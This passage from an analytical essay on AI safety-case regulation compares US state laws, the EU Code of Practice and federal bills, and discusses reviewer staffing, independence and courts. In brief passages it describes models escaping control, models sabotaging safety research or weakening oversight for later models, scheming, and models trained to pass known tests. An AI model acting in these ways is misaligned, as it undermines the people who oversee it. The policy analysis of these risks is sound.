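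2,500 reports × 4 months ÷ 12 months ≈ 833 full-time reviewers

Buildings are much more alike than AI models, so most reports should take far less time. Their similarity also makes rules worth writing, because by Kaplow's reasoning a requirement that settles one question about fire doors could save effort in thousands of buildings. A regulator of frontier AI would have far fewer cases to read, but could reuse much less of what it learned from each.

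The regulator uses fixed rules to decide which buildings to examine first. According to Chambers and Partners' *A Year of Transition for the Building Safety Regulator*, these buildings include those over 30 metres with at least 11 homes, shorter ones with more than 378 homes, and any with a type of combustible metal cladding. They also include blocks built from large concrete panels between 1957 and 1973, especially where nobody is sure whether builders strengthened them. A simple threshold works well here because a mistake changes only when an expert looks at the building.

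The designers of the old concrete blocks, like those of the Nimrod, wrote no safety case, so today's owners have to reconstruct the original reasoning, sometimes without reliable records. After the Nimrod crash, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, warned against trying to recreate the safety case that engineers should have written decades earlier. They advised looking for present hazards and deciding which need fixing first. The same advice would suit a safety case for an AI model that a company has already trained.

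Rejecting a safety case also has less effect when people already live in the building. The regulator can withhold a certificate and order improvements, but the residents usually stay during the work. An offshore regulator can stop a platform from operating, and an AI law could let a regulator block a model's release. Once millions of people depend on a model, though, a regulator might be as reluctant to switch it off as to empty a block of flats.

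The regulator's best-known delays are in approving building work. Developers need its permission before they start building or altering a tall block (gateway 2), and often again when they finish (gateway 3). The published figures for these stages show what can happen when a new regulator receives a lot of technical documents, but they don't measure how well or how quickly it assesses safety case reports.

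Between 9 February and 1 May 2026, the regulator made 323 gateway 2 decisions and approved 71%, according to NFRC's *BSR Update* (2026). Another 298 applications were invalid or withdrawn, so only about 37% of the applications that left the queue were approved. At that rate, the 1,367 still waiting would take about six months to clear, even with no new applications.

Gateway 3 was slow too. Fire Safety Matters' *Gateway 2 application approvals rising at BSR* reported that in a later 12-week period the regulator made only 16 decisions, which took a median of 20 weeks.

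Bad applications must explain some of the delay, since so many were invalid or withdrawn, though unclear guidance can produce bad applications. Staffing seems to matter too. The Smoke Control Association's *Latest data reveals rise in Gateway 2 approvals* reports that the regulator moved 64 outside specialists directly into the teams that handle applications, and that its recent changes were starting to improve approval rates and speed. Those improvements didn't require a change to the legal test.

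According to the same source, 176 of the regulator's own staff work on these applications, along with 506 outside specialists, including structural engineers, building inspectors and fire service staff. Outsiders make up about three quarters of the total. Using outside experts is a sensible way to start quickly, and an AI regulator would probably have to do the same. But the Ministry of Defence also had an outside expert, QinetiQ, and it still needed someone on its own staff to ask whether QinetiQ had read the reports.

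## How AI laws and bills decide whether a developer's safety work is good enough

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but none of these laws lets an official reject a developer's safety plan as inadequate. They mostly require the developer to have a plan and follow it. The legislatures of California and New York first passed tougher bills that prohibited "unreasonable" risk, but California's governor vetoed one and New York's had the other rewritten. The European Union goes further and asks companies to justify the risk from each model. The US federal government has used an unpublished test to hold back models.

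| Measure | What the developer provides | Words of the test | Who judges | If the work is poor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Safety protocol before training; yearly outside audit | "Reasonable care" to avoid "unreasonable risk" | The developer, then the Attorney General and a court | Lawsuit |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Published framework; report on each model | None for the result | The developer; the Attorney General enforces | Fine of up to $1 million, but only for breaking the framework, misleading people or failing to report |
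| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | Safety protocol; records of tests | No release with an "unreasonable risk" | The developer, then the Attorney General and a court | Fine of up to $10 million, then $30 million; court order |
| RAISE Act, as amended (from 2027) | Framework "in detail"; report on each model | None for the result | A new state office; the Attorney General enforces | As in California, but up to $3 million for later violations |
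| Illinois (audits from 2028) | As in California, plus a yearly outside audit | "Substantially complied" | A private auditor; the Attorney General enforces | As in New York |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Framework; report justifying each model's risks | "Appropriate", "adequate" | The European Commission | Fines, or an order to restrict or withdraw the model |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Precautions for a private verifier to examine | "Adequate to ensure" that benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Licensed private verifiers | Suspension, if the Commerce Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
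| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Tests, safety plan, public reports | A foreseeable, near-term risk of a disaster | A federal judge, when the Commerce Department asks | Court order halting the model |
| US federal practice since June 2026 | Early access to the model | Unpublished | Federal officials | Export controls or a limited release |

### How "unreasonable risk" dropped out of state law

California's legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) in August 2024. The bill would have required a developer to have a written safety protocol before it started training a very large model. The protocol had to set out protections that would fulfil the developer's duty to take "reasonable care" not to produce a model with an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.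 The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed such a risk.

The bill required a protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed them. An outsider could then check, for example, whether a company had run a certain test every month as promised. The bill relied on "reasonable care" to decide whether a monthly test was enough.

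Under the bill, the developer would have decided for itself whether the remaining risk was reasonable, without needing anyone's approval in advance. The Attorney General could have sued if the state disagreed. From 2026, an outside auditor would also have checked each year whether the developer was complying with the bill's duties, including the ban on unreasonable risk. The auditor could hardly have checked this without judging whether the safeguards were good enough.

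Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of large models, and that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. Both objections concern which models the bill covered. Yet its successor, SB 53, still selects models by the computing power used to train them, and drops the ban on unreasonable risk. The California State Assembly's analysis called the new approach "very light-touch" and said it relied on transparency to keep developers safe and accountable.

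Much the same happened in New York. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, prohibited developers from releasing a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would then amend it. In her memorandum, she complained that the act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says she had reportedly threatened to replace the entire text with California's law or veto it. The amendments repealed the ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk and cut the maximum fine for a first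 violation from $10 million to $1 million.

The legislature answered Hochul's complaint by removing the word "unreasonable" rather than defining it. This fits the view that adequacy is hard to define, but it's weak evidence, because a governor who simply wanted a less strict law might have made the same demand.

In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (2025), the law professor Peter Salib defended the bills' use of vague terms such as "appropriate" and "unreasonable" against critics who wanted them spelled out. He argued that all laws contain some vague terms, so the complaint would count against any law. He also argued that open standards are useful when nobody yet knows the best precautions, because each company can choose the ones that do the least harm to innovation. Salib summarized the California and New York bills as requiring companies to publish a concrete plan and to act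 reasonably, but only the requirement to publish a plan survived.

Salib is right that vagueness alone is a poor reason to reject a law, but this doesn't show that an attorney general could tell a reasonable risk from an unreasonable one. Salib conceded that the critics weren't exactly wrong, including when they said that the state offices that would have enforced these bills had limited resources.

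### Writing a plan and following it

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, safeguards and cybersecurity. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), one of the ten is how the developer reviews the "adequacy" of its safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The statute leaves the developer to decide what "adequacy" means.

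The legislature wrote in its opening findings that safety would depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but none of the duties that follow requires due care.

A company that breaks its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, the point at which the rules for large developers begin. A larger problem is that the law gives developers a reason to make vague promises. A developer that promises eight weeks of testing breaks the law if it stops after six, but a promise of "suitable testing" is almost impossible to break. A developer can also drop an inconvenient promise if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days, and the law does not require the justification to be a good one.

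Publication may still do some good, because a bad plan can embarrass a company and outsiders can compare what developers promise. SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they tell the Attorney General about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, even when the company has broken no rule. But the law provides no way to stop a release after such a report.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, copies most of California's text. It requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" the same ten subjects. Under that wording, the state could object to a vague framework, but a detailed description of a bad plan would meet the requirement.

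New York went further by creating an office in its Department of Financial Services with the power to write rules. DWT points out that California gave no agency such broad power, and that New York's department has regulated cybersecurity for nearly a decade. The office could demand more information from developers, such as details of what happened after an incident. It is less clear that it could decide how safe a model has to be, because its rules must implement the act, which no longer contains a limit on risk.

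From January 2027, the amended act also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. A company that gives false information in it can be penalised $1,000 a day, while a company that publishes a poor safety plan in detail and follows it faces no penalty.

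Illinois has a similar rule and is the first state to also require outside audits. Its House passed the bill 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it in July. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audits a significant step beyond the California and New York laws.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any important departures, and assess the company's internal controls. In Case B, the 400-page safety case, testers gave a dangerous model only one attempt at each task. Despite this flaw, the auditor could truthfully report that the company had followed its framework if the framework promised the industry's twelve usual tests and the company ran all twelve. Major Holden made the same complaint about railway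 auditors.

An audit can only be as demanding as the duties it covers. SB 1047 also required an audit of compliance, but one of the duties it covered was to avoid unreasonable risk.

The Illinois act does give an auditor one way to consider whether a safety case is adequate. Like the other two state laws, it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That ban is in the same section as the audit requirement, and the auditor has to check compliance with the whole section. On a plain reading, the auditor should therefore check whether Case B's claim that the model is too weak to do serious harm is false or misleading. An auditor who noticed the test settings would have good reason to conclude that it is.

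But the company would have a defence, because the ban exempts honest statements that were "reasonable under the circumstances". If every developer tests with one attempt, the claim may well count as reasonable. So a court in Illinois could still end up deciding what is reasonable, but it would be judging the company's statement rather than the risk. The same defence would probably protect a developer in an honest dispute like the one between METR and Anthropic over whether Anthropic's models had crossed a warning threshold.

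State officials may also see less than the auditor does, because the act gives them a redacted audit report. SB 1047 would have given California's Attorney General the unredacted report on request.

### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act applies its safety requirements to models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Companies can follow a Code of Practice to show that they comply. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories to the code's Safety and Security chapter.

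This chapter comes closer to requiring a safety case than any of the American state laws. A company has to report to the Commission's AI Office on each model, justify its conclusion that the remaining risks are acceptable, and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case similarly asked what observed behaviour would make the case invalid. But under the chapter, each company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk and can release a model without waiting for the AI Office to accept its report.

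Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to "mitigate the risks"* complains that the word "appropriate" appeared 107 times in this chapter of the Code's third draft, published in 2025. The essay calls most of the individual requests sensible, but warns that a junior official in Brussels might end up deciding what the word means. It compares this with nuclear power, where it blames vague instructions to be "prudent" for decades of excessive caution.

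One of the essay's examples shows why the drafters left so much open. A researcher asks 100 copies of a model to plan a nuclear fusor, a small fusion device, and order the parts online, and six succeed. Should the company pause training? What if 60 succeed? The answer might also depend on whether the model is for a few employees or for hundreds of millions of people. A drafter who wrote "pause at 10%" would have no good reason to prefer 10% to 5% or 30%, and would need another figure for every other task.

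The essay concedes that the vagueness reflects a current lack of good enough tools for regulating AI development, but still concludes that the draft gave the AI Office too much power.

Some uses of "appropriate" are much vaguer than others, so counting the word overstates the problem. The draft said companies should assess risks at "appropriate milestones" during training, with examples such as every two- to fourfold increase in computing power. A company could defend almost any schedule under that wording. The final Code, as quoted by Kodama and Chen, calls for "appropriate security mitigations to meet the Security Goal". The company must first name the attackers it means to keep out, including outside criminals and other non-state attackers, its own insiders, and the model itself if it tries to escape. A reviewer can then ask whether the mitigations would stop those attackers.

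The final text of the Code still depends heavily on words like "adequate", which describes the access evaluators should have to the model, documents, time, staff and computing power. A number sometimes helps, such as the Code's recommendation of at least 20 business days of access before release. (According to Inference Magazine, the third draft gave outside evaluators only seven days.) But 20 days might be plenty for a small update and far too little for a model that can do things no earlier model could. The Code also says that outside evaluators should have adequate time and resources, but a company can skip the outside evaluation if a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

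The Act treats companies that don't sign the Code, such as Meta, more as a safety-case law would. They must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". The company makes the argument, and a public authority judges whether it is adequate. Official guidelines suggest that the company compare its own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. The Code is therefore the standard even for companies that rejected it, and many of its criteria rely on the word "appropriate".

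Signatories were expected to follow the Code from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for one violation. These powers give companies much more reason to care how the AI Office interprets "appropriate".

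Britain has long experience with safety cases but has not yet written its rules for AI. It is too early to tell whether AISI's planned international standards will require a plan, a set of test results or an argument that somebody can reject.

### Federal bills and the burden of proof

The FRONTIER Act addresses more directly than the state laws whether a developer's safety work is good enough. But if the private verifiers found a model's safeguards inadequate, that would not be enough to suspend the model. The Commerce Secretary would still have to find an imminent catastrophic risk.

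Anthropic's draft bill, which the company has shared with members of Congress, also separates the review from the power to stop a model. According to Baker Botts, developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report on new models. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer. They would have 72 hours to tell the department about any imminent risk that the bill covers.

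The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would be the only federal agency allowed to block a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C.

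This reverses the burden of proof that a safety-case regime places on the company, so the company can sell a model even if nobody can tell whether it is safe.

The burden of proof can determine whether a model is released. Suppose the best reviewers have read all the evidence and think there is a 20% chance that a model could soon cause a disaster. If a safety-case law required the developer to show with 95% confidence that it could not, the developer would fail and the model would stay unreleased. If the government instead had to show that the danger was more likely than not, the government would fail and the release would go ahead. Under these two rules, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof whenever the reviewers' estimate is between 5% and 50%. Better evidence would push many estimates out of that range, so the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is weak, as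 it is for frontier AI.

The burden of proof also affects what a developer wants to find out. A developer that needs approval has a reason to run a difficult test, because leaving it out creates a gap in its case. If the government has to prove danger, the developer may be better off without the result. The compulsory tests and outside evaluators in Anthropic's draft would reduce this problem, as long as the evaluators can insist on the difficult tests.

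The words "near-term" also exclude many slower risks. A model that gradually sabotaged safety research, making a disaster likely several years later, might pose no near-term risk that a judge could recognise. A reviewer of a safety case could ask about that danger from the start.

There are reasonable arguments for Anthropic's approach, which would rarely block a harmless model and would require officials to convince a judge before shutting down a company they dislike. In The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, a company spokesperson says that the proposal would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments". That is true when the government can prove the danger in time, but the bill would be much less useful against a model whose dangers nobody has yet demonstrated.

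Another federal bill from 2026, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would prohibit a kind of system, as its title says, without requiring anyone to judge whether a developer's safety work is adequate. Someone would still have to decide which systems the ban covers.

### Federal decisions without a published test

While Congress considered these bills, the Trump administration was already deciding which models companies could release. On 2 June 2026 the president signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Al Habtoor Research Centre notes that the order explicitly created no compulsory licence. Just Security adds that the order could not lawfully have created one without authority from an existing or new statute.

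Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its existing export control powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. It lifted the controls by letter at the start of July, but reserved the right to reimpose them "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane's analysis, *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, points out that the letter defined no criteria for reimposing the controls, guaranteed no process and set no standard for other developers. Anthropic's customers had no say in imposing or lifting the controls.

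OpenAI followed on 26 June, confirming that under pressure from the administration it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted organisations. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did not want this to become "the long-term default".

In early August the administration reportedly finished a framework for reviewing frontier models but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). "De facto licensing system" is a fair description, although a licensing system is normally based on a statute and sets out what applicants have to show. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the arrangement a "shadow AI policy" that shapes the industry without spelling out the rules.

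These decisions are the main American exception to the pattern in the state laws. Officials seem to have judged the danger from particular models, and they could act on that judgement at once. In the terms of safety-case laws, the test was whether the developer had satisfied the regulator. But the offshore regulations at least specify what an operator must demonstrate and require the regulator to explain each change it demands.

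Because of the secrecy, outsiders also can't tell good judgement from bad. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the action against Anthropic "arbitrary", and suggests that officials were less worried by the model than annoyed with the company, which had insisted on limits to the military use of Claude. That may be unfair, but the government can't easily refute it, having given outsiders no criteria to compare with the evidence. Other developers can't learn much from the decision either, so one of the main advantages of judging case by case is lost.

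Keeping the government's test questions secret can make sense. An AI developer that knew them could train a model to pass, much as Volkswagen could cheat on emissions tests because it knew how they worked. Publishing some of the questions might also help people who want to build weapons. Neither reason applies to the standard for accepting a safety case, so the government could say how much risk it will accept and what a developer has to show without revealing the questions.

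## Continuing expert judgement: staff, independence and the courts

A regulator that accepts a safety case is judging one model, on the evidence available at the time, for the uses its developer has described. The model, the evidence and the uses all change, so experts can't decide once what counts as adequate and have a legislature write it into law.

The evidence about a model's safety can change even if the model does not. In July 2026 Britain's AISI warned that cheap tests may understate a model's cyber risk, because the result depends on how much computing power the testers use. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute: "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". If a developer relied on a £10,000 test in January and somebody repeats it with £1 million in June, the regulator may have to reconsider the same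 model.

A safety case can also become wrong because the world around the model changes. In October 2026, AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. Governments and companies shut down sites to protect them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. An older model might be too weak to find such a flaw but strong enough to exploit it once someone has published the details, so a safety case that was right in September could be wrong by November.

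Approving one model can also undermine the safety case for the next. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how a model could weaken its developer's safety systems, on purpose or because staff come to rely on it too much, and how a later model could exploit the weakened systems. A reviewer who assumed oversight was still as good as a year earlier would miss this.

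Feakins and colleagues criticise another paper for suggesting that testing can stop once a developer has one compelling safety case. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York, was already complaining about safety-case "shelf-ware" in 2008.

### Expiry dates, triggers and monitoring

The simplest way to make a regulator look again is to give each approval an expiry date. Buhl and colleagues mention two years as an example. Their sketch of a safety case also allowed for a year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts that people use with a model. Anyone can tell when a date has passed, but the right date depends on the speed of progress. If tools improved 1.9 times as fast as expected, which is METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's models sped up, a year's allowance would run out in about six months:

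12 months ÷ 1.9 ≈ 6.3 months

A law can also name events that require a new safety case. The events Buhl and colleagues suggest are a new jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety training) or a significant upgrade. These events track changes in risk more closely than a fixed date does, but somebody has to decide which upgrades are significant. Developers change their products constantly and have an obvious reason to call most changes minor.

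Requiring new approval for every change would also be dangerous. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends comparing the risk of an update with the risk of not making it, since an update may fix a critical flaw. A sensible law would probably let a developer tighten a safeguard immediately and explain afterwards, but require approval before loosening one.

Engineers have also proposed connecting the safety case to data from the system in use. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) credits Denney, Pai and Habli with the term for this, "dynamic safety cases". The developer picks measurements that show whether particular claims still hold, and updates the case when those measurements change.

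For example, suppose a developer claims in its safety case that attackers get past a safeguard once in 1,000 attempts, because that happened once in 1,000 tests. After release, the developer records 9,000 real attempts, of which 39 succeed. Pooling the results gives 40 successes in 10,000 attempts, or one in 250. This is four times the rate in the safety case, so any risk estimate based on the original rate has to change.

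More elaborate methods keep track of how much evidence there is. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses a system that divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. In the standard version, with *r* observations for the claim and *s* against it:

belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

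uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

A claim that nobody has tested has an uncertainty of 1, while a claim with 49 observations for it and 49 against has an uncertainty of 0.02, with belief and disbelief at 0.49 each. A single probability might be 50% for both, but a regulator should ask for tests of the first claim and should probably reject the second.

Deciding what to do with the new numbers is harder. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) argues that existing approaches give limited guidance on how to change a safety case in response to measurements. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) finds that methods for updating a case while a system runs are poorly connected to the checks engineers made when they designed the system.

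This work is mostly about machines such as self-driving cars, which often fail in small ways that engineers can count. A frontier developer can count only the attacks it notices. If attackers got better at hiding, the recorded success rate might fall while the true rate rose, and the dynamic safety case would make the model look safer. Monitoring data can therefore give a regulator reason to reopen a case, but it is much weaker evidence that the model is still safe.

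### Richard Ngo's objection

If experts have to keep judging, a lot depends on who they are. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised this in an online discussion of safety cases, where he described a range of possible laws. At one end, the law lists what AI companies must do and a regulator enforces the list. At the other end, companies must provide a safety case, and whatever satisfies the regulator counts as one.

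The list is inflexible, but everybody knows what the regulator is supposed to do. Under the open-ended law, the regulator can approve anything. Ngo thought this could go badly wrong if the regulator did not care about the most important threats. Even a regulator that did care would be easier to pressure than one bound by the list, because a politician could ask it to find a reason to approve a particular case in the national interest.

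One person replied that this could be said of any regulation, and that the real question, whether rules should be fixed or flexible, has little to do with safety cases. Ngo answered that a fixed list is less open to capture, at least once the bill has passed. The objection is partly right, since a law based on "reasonable care" has the same weakness. But Ngo was comparing degrees of discretion, and a law that requires only that the regulator be satisfied gives the regulator about as much discretion as a law can.

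Buhl and colleagues point out that industry may find it easier to lobby the people who write rules than the people who review safety cases. New York's governor and legislature removed the ban on unreasonable risk before the RAISE Act took effect, so the ban was gone before any regulator could enforce it too leniently. But Buhl and colleagues also think regulators who don't have to write rules may develop less expertise of their own and rely more on what companies tell them.

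Another reply was that many agencies do a good job, and that American law makes them listen to outsiders. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires agencies to take comments on new rules, but not on a decision about one company's application, which is where Ngo expected the pressure. The act also requires an agency to give brief reasons when it denies an application but not when it grants one, so a regulator under pressure would find it easier to say yes.

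The same person defended the "revolving door", in which people move between companies and their regulators, because each side learns what the other knows. AISI has certainly gained from this. Jade Leung, whom the government made its vice-chair in September 2026, previously led the governance team at OpenAI, according to the AI Security Institute. People who understand frontier models and have never worked for a developer would be hard to find, but a reviewer who hopes to return to a developer has a reason not to annoy it.

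In another discussion, *ai regulation is unsafe*, a commenter defended regulation more bluntly, saying that it often goes wrong but having none would be worse. This doesn't answer Ngo, who was comparing a flexible law with a simpler one.

Legislators can narrow the regulator's discretion without defining adequacy. Besides setting the risk limit, they could list the threats that every safety case must address and require the regulator to publish its reasons for approvals as well as refusals. If the list included biological weapons, a regulator that ignored them would be breaking the law, but one that considered them carelessly might not be, and it would take another expert to recognise the carelessness.

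### Who could do the judging

| Judge | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government agency | Can have legal power to demand evidence and stop a model | Pays less than developers; politicians can put pressure on it |
| Licensed private evaluators | Can offer higher pay and grow quickly | May depend on developers for business |
| Expert panel | Attracts people who would not take a full-time government job | Has little time, and usually only gives advice |
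| Courts after harm | Know what went wrong | Act too late to prevent a catastrophe |

An expert panel that can't prevent a bad approval can still make it more embarrassing for the regulator. In November 2020, outside advisers to the FDA voted almost unanimously that the evidence for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab was inadequate. The FDA approved the drug the following June, and three of the advisers resigned. Because the votes were public, everybody could see that the agency had overruled its experts. A panel on AI would have to work partly in secret, so its disagreements might be less visible.

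Courts have the advantage of ruling after an accident, so they do not need to predict anything. A judge can ask whether the developer was negligent, and Buhl and colleagues suggest using its safety case as evidence. But the threat of damages works badly for the largest risks, because a developer can lose only what it has. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, and its developer is worth $500 billion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $500 million, so it would save money by not spending $2 billion on a safeguard that removed the whole risk.

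That leaves an agency or private evaluators to make the decision beforehand, perhaps with a panel to check them.

### What the existing agencies can do

AISI is the best-equipped government body of this kind. DSIT, its parent department, says the institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 of the most advanced models. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its budget at about £66 million a year, compared with $10 million for the equivalent American agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for AISI. The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff, who also work on research and innovation policy.

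Most job offers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) are between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its August advertisement *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026). At the top level, the £145,000 consists of a base salary of £74,605 and a "technical allowance" of £70,395. Without that allowance, AISI would presumably lose many of its applicants. Luke Cavanaugh and Harry Camilleri say in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that AISI still pays less than private companies but has attracted top technical people.

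Whether 100 people are enough depends on how thoroughly they review each case. Suppose twelve developers each submit two safety cases a year, and each takes four person-months, as the outside review of DeepMind's did:

24 cases × 4 months ÷ 12 months = 8 full-time reviewers

That looks easy. But the DeepMind reviewers read a published document and ran no tests on the model. If a proper review took 16 person-months, and each case needed a new review every quarter, the regulator would need 128 reviewers:

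24 cases × 4 reviews × 16 months ÷ 12 months = 128 full-time reviewers

They would also need enough computing power for the expensive tests that AISI says are the most informative.

AISI's bigger problem is that it has no legal right to see a model. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days. British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, but AISI said that Anthropic had given nobody outside the US access to its Mythos 5.1 model, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The article quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

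A statute could help, and Mondaq reports that a parliamentary committee wants one, along with an independent body to oversee AI. Britain could then stop companies from selling models that AISI had not examined, but it could not easily make an American company hand over a model used only in the US, especially if the American government objected.

It is also unclear whether AISI should be the regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with people from industry, universities and civil society, argued that AISI should be an independent technical body without regulatory powers, because companies cooperate with it as a trusted adviser. That argument was more convincing when access seemed secure. After September 2026, an adviser that depends on goodwill looks rather weak, though a separate regulator could still use AISI's tests.

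Later events have better supported the paper's warning about independence. Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was supposed to become independent of the government but never did, which the Tony Blair Institute thinks made it less effective. AISI remains part of DSIT, and Leung also advises the government's AI Taskforce on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Being close to ministers helps an adviser get heard, but a regulator needs independence because it sometimes has to refuse a model that ministers want.

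Buhl and colleagues suggest that a new review body could start by giving advice and get the power to decide later. Before anything depended on its advice, its staff would get some practice and outsiders could compare the advice with what happened.

### When the developer pays the evaluator

Private evaluators are not bound by government pay limits, but someone has to pay them. If developers choose their own evaluators, a strict evaluator may lose customers to a lenient one.

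Financial auditing has long had this problem. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. Congress then banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect auditors, but companies still choose and pay their auditors.

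An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives a much better idea of how much payment distorts judgement than a single scandal can. Factories there hired private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists found that the auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit for particles in the air, when the real figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had some of the measurements repeated. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

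This is strong evidence that the arrangement matters, but the changes were made together, so the experiment can't show which had the most effect. AI regulators could easily copy the random assignment and the central fund. The Tony Blair Institute already saw a strong case for having industry contribute to the cost of testing, and a fee paid to the regulator would let developers pay without choosing who judges them. Repeating the measurements is harder to copy, because a second inspector can measure the smoke from the same chimney, but a second reviewer of a safety case may disagree for honest reasons, as the 2006 study of fallacies showed.

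Aviation goes further than auditing, because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing's employees did this for the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. During development, Boeing had given flight-control software more power to push the plane's nose down, and key FAA officials did not know. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who responded about this kind of work said they felt undue pressure.

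The FAA delegates partly because it could never hire enough engineers, and flying became extremely safe under this system. Delegation can therefore work, but the 737 MAX shows the danger of delegating so much that the regulator can't tell when an earlier judgement is out of date. An AI regulator with a handful of experts and a long list of licensed evaluators could have the same problem.

Reviewers can also depend on developers for access, as well as for money. METR takes no payment from developers, but it could review Anthropic's private evidence only because the company agreed to show it. Governments can become dependent too. OpenAI and Anthropic will give a British government programme on biological threats up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The credits do not go to AISI,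 but they might influence a minister deciding whether to support a refusal.

### How a refused developer would go to court

Suppose the United States passes a law requiring an adequate safety case, and the regulator rejects Case B, the 400-page document for a dangerous model that testers gave one attempt at each task. The developer could sue and argue that "adequate" means passing the industry's usual tests, which the model did.

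Until 2024, a court would probably have accepted the regulator's reading of an unclear word if that reading was reasonable. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court ended this practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. If the law said only that nobody may release a model without an adequate safety case, a judge with no training in AI might end up defining "adequate".

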